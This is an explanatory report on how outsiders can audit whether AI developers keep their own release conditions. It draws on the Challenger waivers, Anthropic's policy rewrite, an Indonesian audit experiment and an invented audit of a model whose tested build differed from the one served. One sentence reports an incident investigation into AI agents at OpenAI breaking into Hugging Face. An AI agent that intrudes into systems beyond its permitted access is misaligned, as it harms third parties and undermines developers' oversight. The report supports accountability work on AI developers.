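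American companies, by contrast, do not write the accounting rules that their auditors apply. Gallagher points out that a nonprofit board writes those rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

### How exceptions become normal

A rule can also weaken through many decisions that don't look like breaches to the people making them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in the history of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings for years. Vaughan called the process that followed the "normalization of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains this as departures from norms, such as safety protocols, becoming ingrained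 in an organisation.

When a shuttle flight damaged the O-rings, NASA's engineers would investigate, apply a fix and fly again. They took each safe return as evidence that they understood the problem. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived the requirements for O-rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives three reasons why the warnings came to seem less serious. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with less. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that engineers saw it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

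The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had placed a launch constraint on the shuttle in July 1985, after a primary seal appeared to have failed on an earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Three senior officials involved in the final review before Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

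Vaughan, however, writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem. The two accounts are compatible if senior officials knew that the seals eroded but not that the problem had triggered a formal bar to launch. Similarly, an AI developer's board may know that a safeguard has weaknesses without knowing that staff have repeatedly waived the condition meant to address them.

NASA had people whose job was to check. Its four-tier Flight Readiness Review encouraged engineers to challenge each other's assessments, but senior reviewers relied on the project teams for their information, so the review "ratified" the decision to keep flying, in Vaughan's word. The internal safety staff depended on NASA for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected too rarely to catch problems that engineers had not already labelled serious.

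After the accident, the commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without giving it that authority, and the safety teams at its centres still drew their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam. Vaughan found much the same pattern of decisions behind both accidents.

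Schedule pressure contributed, but it did not override every concern. NASA stopped flights to repair obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long analysis of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Managers and engineers also believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the procedures, including those for granting waivers.

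AI developers face many ambiguous warnings of this kind, and a series of uneventful releases could reassure them in the same way. The evidence that this has already happened is thin, because developers publish few of their waivers. Vaughan's study is also a limited guide to how often accepted exceptions end badly, because she worked backwards from two disasters and did not count the anomalies NASA accepted without harm. She was on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia, so the board's agreement with her explanation is not independent confirmation.

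### Rewriting the rule

A developer that finds a condition too burdensome can change it instead of breaking it. The most important example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Under the previous version, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that they were sufficient. This implied that it would otherwise pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this promise always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second widened the exception to cover a competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds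 without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with more modest ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the protections already in place, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped the lower of its two automated-research thresholds and the commitment to explain, once a model crossed that threshold, how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

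Anthropic gave three reasons: the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others of the danger, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strongest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

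Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said more bluntly that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no way to have the safeguards ready without a pause that might last for years. He thought a company pausing alone would look alarmist and help its rivals. He also denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main goal of these policies. He had hoped the policies would prompt companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators something to build on.

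Many readers had understood the policy differently. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Another argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this. He also denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, saying the rewrite had taken him about a year of effort.

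Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the policy change as a matter of trust, and lists a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments that Anthropic abandoned. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, quoted by Gallagher, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

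Much of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Karnofsky does not believe that a policy like this would make any leading developer stop or significantly slow down. If he is right, the old promise offered less protection than it seemed to, and withdrawing it was more honest than keeping it. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to roughly this view. They also think, however, that the promise raised the reputational cost of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that a report admitting to high risk would cause less alarm than a pause. Anthropic therefore reduced its own L in the inequality. Critics are right to regard that as a loss, even if the company would probably have used its exception.

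### When is a revision evasion?

Rules for a new technology will contain mistakes, and a company that can't correct them will end up enforcing bad rules. Karnofsky argues that people should judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser rule is worse. That is reasonable when outsiders can assess the merits, but they often lack the test results to do so. They can more easily establish whether the company changed the rule before or after the result that would have triggered it, whether it published its reasons, and who approved the change.

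The timing counts against OpenAI's narrow reading of its rule on misalignment safeguards, because the company published that reading only when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic also lengthened its testing interval in 2024 after missing the deadline, although it argued that rushing the tests would have been worse.

Version 3.0 does well on reasons, which Anthropic and Karnofsky published at length, but its timing is less clear. Anthropic says it acted before reaching the higher levels, and Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025. He thought that waiting until the last moment would send a much worse signal to other developers. However, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic published its difficult judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the lower automated-research threshold, and two weeks later the new version removed that threshold. Karnofsky's year of work makes it unlikely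 that this judgement prompted the rewrite, but the company was plainly close to the threshold.

A developer also knows how its unreleased models are performing, so it can change a rule months before the public learns that the rule was about to apply. One remedy would be to apply a revised rule only to models whose training begins after the change. Approval by someone outside the company would also help. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 does not name who approved it.

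### Does a higher chance of audit change conduct?

No one has run an experiment on whether audits make AI developers follow their release conditions. The economist Benjamin Olken ran one on village road-building in Indonesia, where officials were tempted to steal from the budget. It covered 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be audited for certain by the government's audit agency, while the other 325 kept the usual chance of about 4%. Officials learned of the audit after receiving the funding award but before construction began, and they knew that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

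To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. His team checked local prices, asked workers about their wages and compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. They also built short test roads to estimate how much material is normally lost without theft.

The share of road spending that was missing was 27.7% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages that expected one. If audits had no effect, a gap at least this large (8.5 percentage points) would arise by chance 5.8% of the time (p = 0.058), which narrowly misses the conventional standard of statistical significance. Including smaller works such as culverts gives a drop of 9.1 points, which meets the standard. One alternative analysis of the roads alone gives a drop of only 4.8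 points, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

Most of the audits' effect seems to have come from the threat of being audited. Olken found no significant difference between villages that auditors visited during construction and those they visited only afterwards. The auditors may also have been corruptible, as J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* notes that people often considered their agency corrupt.

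Even when an audit was guaranteed, almost a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as absent receipts or improper tendering, and did not prove theft. Criminal prosecution was rare. The effect was largest where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Guaranteeing an audit therefore does not make p = 1 in the inequality, because the auditor still has to find convincing evidence and someone has to act on it.

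Some officials may also have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. They might have been hired because they were more reliable workers, but Olken considers favouritism somewhat more likely.

He also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the monitoring. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance at public meetings about the accounts by roughly 40%, but neither the invitations nor anonymous comment forms significantly reduced total missing spending. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' participation had a large effect where there was no audit, but that the effect disappeared where there was one. If something similar happened in AI, official audits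 could lead watchdog groups and employees to pay less attention, which would offset part of the audits' benefit.

The comparison with AI developers is loose. A typical village received about $8,800, the auditors worked for the government, and Olken could measure the missing material by digging up the road. An AI company has far more money at stake and controls most of the evidence. The experiment also raised the chance of an audit from almost nothing to certainty, so it does not show what a modest increase would achieve. Still, it gives reason to expect that developers will respond to an audit they know is coming, mostly in the areas it covers.

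## How does an auditor test a release condition against an actual deployment?

An auditor tests a release condition by finding out which model users received and what the developer had done by then, and comparing both with the rule. Published documents rarely contain enough information for this. A system card describes the tests a company ran, but readers have to trust that the company then served the model it had tested.

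### What counts as a compliance audit

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of work, and some of the best-known examples do not check whether anyone followed a rule.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with each of these four areas counting equally. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion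 would score 54%.

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard. They also work for SaferAI, which helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. For an auditor, the main limitation is that the researchers read only the frameworks, so a company that promises a lot and does little would score well. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

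Evaluators, by contrast, test the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, described how its members use outside assessors but left regulatory compliance assessments out of its report. Incident investigators work backwards from the harm. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Such an investigation may uncover a broken rule, but it covers only the case that went wrong.

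A compliance audit is the only one of these that directly tests whether a company kept its release conditions. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest guide to the subject, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They prefer "review" for checks a company undergoes voluntarily, and they separate compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough to control the risk.

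METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an example of an adequacy review. Anthropic had argued in its risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

### Turning the rule into a criterion

The auditor first has to establish which version of the policy applied on the day of the release. Anthropic lists five versions of its policy that were in force at some point in the first half of 2026. At xAI, the choice of version could decide the result. Stelling and colleagues note that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 dropped. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity. An auditor would find no threshold to apply in the August version, and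 would have to decide whether the draft bound the company at all before using it instead.

Next, the auditor turns the rule into yes-or-no questions. Homewood and colleagues suggest borrowing the control framework that financial auditors use. The company states an objective, then lists the specific measures, called controls, meant to achieve it. In their example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after deployment. The controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. An auditor can use records to check whether each was done.

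Controls are easier to test than the objective, but a company could carry out all of them and still miss it. For example, staff could hold the meeting after each release and leave an outdated safety case unchanged. Before relying on a control, the auditor should therefore ask whether it would achieve the objective, and test the outcome too where possible. It's also better to settle the criterion before looking at the evidence, because otherwise the auditor may unintentionally choose an interpretation that the evidence happens to satisfy.

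### Listing every deployment

The auditor then needs a list of everything the developer deployed during the period. The best source is the serving records, which log which model version answered users' requests and when. The developer's announcements are a poor substitute because the developer chooses what to include in them.

The auditor also needs to start from the releases and look for the matching approvals, because a search that starts from the approval files will never find a release that nobody approved. This makes the completeness of the release list more important than any other part of the procedure. A mistake in checking one release affects only that result, but a release missing from the list escapes every later check.

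Previews are easy to miss because a developer may give a few customers access weeks before the launch. Internal use may not appear in sales records. A model can also remain available through another company after its developer has withdrawn it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

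Updates are harder to list because a model may change while keeping the same name. Abraham and Bucknall report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months across ten documented releases, which a list of names would show as one deployment. Developers can also change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself, by editing its standing instructions, adjusting a misuse filter, giving it new tools or sending some requests to a different model. Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects users and the company does not disclose it.

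If every small adjustment counted as a new deployment, the developer would be testing constantly and the auditor would have thousands of items to check. As a compromise, Abraham and Bucknall propose that the developer log and disclose every change to the surrounding components, but repeat the full evaluation only when the model's abilities or refusals shift beyond a set limit. They offer their numerical limits only as illustrations. An auditor could similarly list every change, then apply whatever retesting requirement the company's own rule contains.

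To check the list, the auditor needs records that someone else in the company keeps for another purpose. Every model version in the billing data should also appear in the serving records. For internal use, which produces no bills, the auditor can compare the list with staff access permissions and the allocation of computing power. Agreement doesn't prove that the list is complete, but someone who wanted to hide a deployment would have to alter all of these records.

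### Matching the tested version to the served one

For each deployment on the list, the auditor checks whether the developer tested the same version that it served. Outsiders can't currently check this. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to models and found that seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in those results. For instance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version the results belong to. A single rater scored the companies, although a co-author later checked the evidence. The study covers only public information, and the companies may well know internally which version each result belongs to.

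Anthropic came closest, since its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. But some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is cautious, but an auditor then has to check which version produced each figure.

Inside the company, the auditor can use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint. If the evaluation team records the fingerprint of the model it tests, the auditor can compute the fingerprint of the file on the serving machines and compare the two. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version this way and lets customers call old versions by their fingerprints, so the method works in a commercial service.

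A matching fingerprint verifies only the files used to compute it. The auditor also has to compare the filters and settings for each route by which customers reach the model. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud by default applies a content filter to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own service does not.

Without access to the files, an auditor can only compare behaviour, and such a comparison can quickly go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from several providers to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the exercise over thirteen months. Of the four models he tested in September 2025, only one was still available to him under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. A model's name staying the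 same is therefore weak evidence that the system hasn't changed. Because this result comes from one model and a test of bias rather than of dangerous abilities, it can't tell an auditor much about how often such changes happen.

According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), methods that rely only on a model's outputs or style often fail to detect realistic attempts to pass one model off as another.

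### Checking the evidence and the approval

Once the versions match, the auditor reads the evidence and puts it in chronological order. The date on a report is less useful than the times at which the testing system recorded the first and last results, because people can finish a report after the release decision and backdate it. The auditor should also look for tests that the rule required but the report leaves out.

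Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. In audits of financial controls, Australia's auditing standards board, AUASB, requires auditors to count a selected item as a deviation if they can't carry out the planned test or a suitable alternative on it. The same rule would suit release conditions, because without it a developer could do better in an audit by losing a bad test result than by keeping it.

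Next, the auditor repeats some of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum counts replication as a "confirmatory" assessment, in which outsiders check the developer's testing instead of applying their own methods. Repeated results will differ a little because most models answer with some randomness. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can move a score near 50% by up to about three percentage points either way. The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would be suspicious, and choose which tests to repeat without consulting the team that ran them.

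The auditor must also establish what the approver knew. A signature dated after the evaluation report is not enough, since the approver may have seen only a summary or an earlier draft. The auditor can use document access logs and meeting papers to check which version each person opened and when. These records don't show whether anyone read it carefully, so the auditor may want to ask approvers privately how they understood the results.

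### Deviations, waivers and the conclusion

If a condition was unmet, the auditor looks for a waiver. A valid waiver names the unmet condition, comes from someone with the authority to grant it, and was written before the release. Without a valid waiver, the auditor records a deviation, even if a waiver written after the release gives good reasons for the deviation.

Auditors should also report valid waivers. A company that waived the same condition for six releases in a row would have no deviations, but readers would want to know about the waivers, just as NASA's managers should have wanted to know about the waivers for the shuttle's booster joint. It also helps to group deviations by consequence, so that a report filed a day late is not given the same weight as a missing evaluation.

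The conclusion should state the rule and version applied, the period, the number of deployments found, the number checked and the result for each. It should also list what the auditor took on trust, because this determines the conclusion's assurance level. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions lapse. For a release condition, the finding that a past release complied remains true, but the assumption that users are still receiving that version can lapse.

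### How many items to check

When there are too many items to examine, auditors check a random sample. Suppose that 5% of a large number of items deviate from the rule. The chance that any one item is clean is 0.95, so the chance of finding at least one deviation in a sample of 59 is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.951

or just over 95%. With 58 items, it is just under. An auditor who checks 59 items and finds no deviations can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the deviation rate is below 5%. The audit guidance of HUD, the US housing department, is slightly more cautious and gives 64 items for the same targets, which it rounds up to 65.

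A deviation rate just below 5% would still mean nearly 100 deviations among 2,000 changes to a model's filters and settings. The auditor also needs a larger sample to support the claim that the rate is below 5% if the sample contains deviations. It takes 93 items with one deviation and about 125 with two. The latter figure agrees with McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reprints figures from the American accountants' institute.

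The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every deviation in the sample. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, notes that evaluating a sample, strictly speaking, concerns only whether deviations are proportionately represented in it, not how the auditor treats the items. An auditor who spots only half of the deviations would need 119 clean items instead of 59.

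Major releases are few enough to make sampling a bad choice. Suppose a developer made 20 releases in a year, 2 of which broke the rule, and the auditor picks 5 at random. The chance that all five come from the 18 compliant releases is

(18/20) × (17/19) × (16/18) × (15/17) × (14/16) ≈ 0.55

so the auditor would miss both deviations about 55% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would need to check 16 of the 20. If only one release had broken the rule, the number would be 19. At that point the auditor may as well check them all, which FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the British audit regulator, lists as a standard alternative to sampling. Sampling is still useful within each release, where there may be thousands of test transcripts or monitoring alerts.

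A larger sample does not make up for an incomplete list of releases. If the developer in the example had actually made 25 releases, an auditor who checked all 20 on the list would have learned nothing about the other five.

### An invented release

Fernhill, an imaginary developer, has a model called Plover 3. Its rule, in force since 1 March 2026, is that no version of a model may go to the public until staff have completed a misuse evaluation on that version, the version has given harmful answers to no more than 2% of the test prompts, and the Release Committee has approved it. Only the committee can waive the rule. In July, an auditor examines the period from 1 April to 30 June and finds these records for Plover 3:

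| Date (2026) | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Build register | Engineers complete build r7, fingerprint 7c1e |
| 6–12 May | Test logs | r7 gives 8 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts (0.8%) |
| 13 May | Serving records | r7 opens to 12 chosen customers |
| 14 May | Evaluation report | Staff report that "Plover 3" passes |
| 18 May | Committee minutes | All three members approve "Plover 3" |
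| 19 May | Engineering ticket | Engineers replace r7 with r8, a compressed copy that costs less to run, fingerprint b94d |
| 20 May | Serving records | r8 opens to the public as "plover-3" |
| 20 May | System card | Fernhill reports the 0.8% result for "Plover 3" |

The auditor first turns the rule into a criterion for each build that reached the public. Before the first public request to that build, staff must have finished the evaluation on a build with the same fingerprint, the evaluated build must have scored 2% or less, and the committee must have approved it.

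Fernhill's news page lists three launches in the period: Plover 2.5 on 14 April, Plover 3 on 20 May and a smaller model, Plover 3 Mini, on 16 June. The serving records also show a fourth deployment, the customer preview of 13 May. Billing data match the serving records. The preview began five days before the committee's approval, but the rule covers only public releases, so the auditor reports it as an observation and not a deviation.

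The fingerprints match for Plover 2.5 and Plover 3 Mini, and the rest of their evidence is in order. Fernhill tested a version of Plover 3 with the fingerprint 7c1e but served one with the fingerprint b94d.

Everything else about Plover 3 looks right. Staff finished the tests on 12 May and the report on 14 May, the committee approved the model on 18 May, and the public got access on 20 May. Access logs show that all three members had opened the report before they voted. An auditor who worked only from these documents would pass the release, because they all refer to "Plover 3" without giving a build number.

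The auditor runs the misuse evaluation again on both builds. This time r7 gives 9 harmful answers and r8 gives 11, both well under the limit of 20. This confirms Fernhill's original result, and r8 would probably have passed if anyone had tested it.

A manager had written "same model, no new review needed" on the engineering ticket. The note is not a waiver, because the manager had no authority to grant one and did not acknowledge that a condition was unmet. The auditor records a deviation because, by 30 June, Fernhill had served r8 to the public for 42 days without the required evaluation or approval. The good result in July makes the deviation less serious but does not remove it. Compression might damage the model's refusals next time, and Fernhill's process would not catch that.

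The auditor concludes that two of the three public deployments met the condition and one did not. The auditor also states in the report that they relied on Fernhill's clocks and access logs, did not compare the misuse filters, and can't vouch for any build introduced after 30 June.

### When the rule is too vague to test

Fernhill might object that a compressed copy is the same "version" of the model. If the rule doesn't define "version", the auditor should ask for any definition or guidance that Fernhill wrote before 20 May, and check how it treated compressed copies in the past. An interpretation that Fernhill offers after the finding deserves much less weight. If two readings remain reasonable, the auditor can test the release against both and publish both results. Plover 3 complied under the broad reading. Publishing both results shows readers that the outcome depends on the meaning of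 "version", which Fernhill could settle by defining the word.

Many real conditions are much vaguer than this. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. An auditor can test only the parts of such a promise that leave records, as with OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized", and should record the rest as "not testable". Homewood and colleagues also accept that a reviewer may have to declare that compliance can't be determined, and suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer wording.

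If a release condition lacks a clear standard, an auditor who applied their own, even a sensible one, would be judging the company by a rule it never adopted, and the company could fairly complain. The auditor can instead propose the standard for future releases. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with conditional ones. For example, a company that "may" consult outside experts could specify the circumstances in which it will.

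If a company has lost the record of a test that its rule clearly required, the auditor can fairly count a deviation, because the company knew what to keep. If the rule is vague, there may be no definite requirement to deviate from. But if vague rules never count as deviations, a company could avoid deviations altogether by writing only untestable conditions. The auditor should therefore report the number of untestable conditions next to the number of deviations. "No deviations in 4 testable conditions; 16 conditions not testable" would give a very different impression from "no deviations".

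### Six choices about the review

Homewood and colleagues divide the planning of a review into six questions, each with three levels of ambition. A company can choose different levels for different questions.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
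| What information can they use? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a light set of controls | Against a detailed set of controls |
| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result publicly; a summary privately to key stakeholders | A summary publicly; detailed results privately to key stakeholders |
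| What happens after a finding of noncompliance? | No delay to any action | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| When do reviews happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Structural information, such as organisation charts, board minutes and published documents, covers how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information includes internal reports and approval emails. Operational information comes from watching and questioning people at work. Technical information comes from the models, test results and system logs.

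Homewood and colleagues think a leading developer could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious option for its first review. Neither is likely to catch the Plover 3 deviation. A minimalist reviewer would read the committee's minutes and the system card, which agree with each other. A more ambitious reviewer would also read the evaluation report and the approval emails, which agree with the other documents. That reviewer would find the problem only if an engineer mentioned the new build in an interview or the papers included the ticket. The serving records are system logs, which appear only in the comprehensive column. A company could reasonably start with a smaller review to learn how the process works, but it should not present the result as evidence that the released model was the tested one.

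Annual reviews also leave a long gap between checks. The auditor found r8 within weeks of the end of the quarter, but a yearly review might have found it many months later. Homewood and colleagues discuss reviews triggered by events such as a planned release, which would take place when the risk is highest. They expect companies to resist these because a review could delay a launch, and they note that problems might go unnoticed between events. They choose the yearly schedule even for the comprehensive option, partly because of cost. Combining automatic fingerprint checks throughout the year with a full annual review might address both concerns.

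### What a review costs the company

The security risk is the most serious drawback that Homewood and colleagues discuss. A reviewer may learn how a company protects its model weights, and a careless or dishonest one could leak that information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure appears to cover outside parties in general, so it doesn't show how risky reviewers are. The proposed protections are standard in banking and defence: vetting reviewers, limiting each one's access to what the task requires, logging the files they open, and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room.

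The most important check in the Fernhill example, matching the tested version to the served one, exposes relatively little confidential information. The auditor needs build names, fingerprints and dates, but doesn't need to take away the weights or read customers' conversations. Repeating the evaluations requires access to the model, but the auditor can run them on the company's own machines.

Reviews are also expensive. Besides the reviewer's fee, they take up the time of managers, lawyers and the staff who find documents and answer questions. Some of these costs are the same whatever the size of the company, so they are a greater burden on small developers. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, involving lawyers early and conducting an internal review first. The internal review could save a lot of time, but it also gives staff a chance to tidy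 the records. The outside auditor should therefore ask for the internal review's findings, including any problems that staff have since fixed.

A reviewer who wrongly reports a deviation can bring the company undeserved bad publicity. Wrongly reporting compliance gives everyone false confidence, and a reviewer may have a reason to do so if the company is a large client. Homewood and colleagues recommend giving reviewers enough information, using more than one firm where expertise is lacking, and avoiding reviewers who sell the company other services. Brundage and colleagues would also give companies a formal chance to correct factual errors before publication, but no influence over the conclusions.

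Employees may also keep quiet out of loyalty, fear of retaliation or uncertainty about their confidentiality agreements. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for people who report problems can help, as can a clear statement from management of what staff are allowed to tell the reviewer. At Fernhill, the engineer who replaced r7 could have quickly explained the problem, but might not have recognized it as a problem.

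## What must an auditor see, and who should pay?

How much a reader can rely on an audit depends on what the auditor saw and who chose and paid the auditor. One auditor might read only Fernhill's committee minutes while another searches its serving records, and their reports could sound equally confident. To show readers this difference, Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from limited assurance at AAL-1 to very high assurance at AAL-4.

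### The four levels

The right-hand column below applies the scheme to release conditions, which are only one of the things it could cover.

| Level, length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could conclude about a release condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, through a programming interface; a few internal documents; interviews about reporting lines | Most of the company's statements about its own conduct | The required documents exist and contain no glaring gaps |
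| AAL-2: months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, records of computing use, decision records and full safety cases; interviews across several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Staff followed the rule for a named deployment |
| AAL-3: several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems and decisions, including internal messages about safety, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Staff followed the rule for every major deployment |
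| AAL-4: continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The company complied, even if it had been trying to cheat |

For release conditions, the biggest step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can notice that a required evaluation report is missing, but can't tell whether staff did what the reports describe. Brundage and colleagues' example conclusion for this level is about a model's hacking ability and doesn't mention any rule. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's evaluations and check that they are examining the model the company has deployed, which would probably have exposed Fernhill's switch from r7 to r8. In the example conclusion for this level, the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed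 for this deployment".

An AAL-2 auditor can still miss a deployment that the company left off its list. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for one version of this problem, where an audit can be right about a company's best-known product without examining a riskier preview build or internal tool. At AAL-3, the auditor could look for such gaps by accounting for the company's computing power, since an undeclared large model still uses a lot of it.

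Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the top two levels out of reach for now, partly for technical reasons. AAL-3 requires software that detects undisclosed training and changes in a model's behaviour. It also requires records of computing use that the company can't quietly alter, and computing use is hard to account for well. Engineers have worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test a tool that lets outsiders run evaluations without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems that no customer used. AAL-4 also requires trustworthy evidence from the chips themselves.

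The other obstacles are organisational. An AAL-3 auditor could examine anything in the company for years, and would work alongside other accredited auditors under a body that inspected the audits. No such body existed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain and attached "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some interest in the demand for audits. But their scheme also lists what each level would miss.

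AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the company under audit pay the auditor. At the lower levels, Brundage and colleagues would let the company pay, with safeguards such as disclosed terms and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

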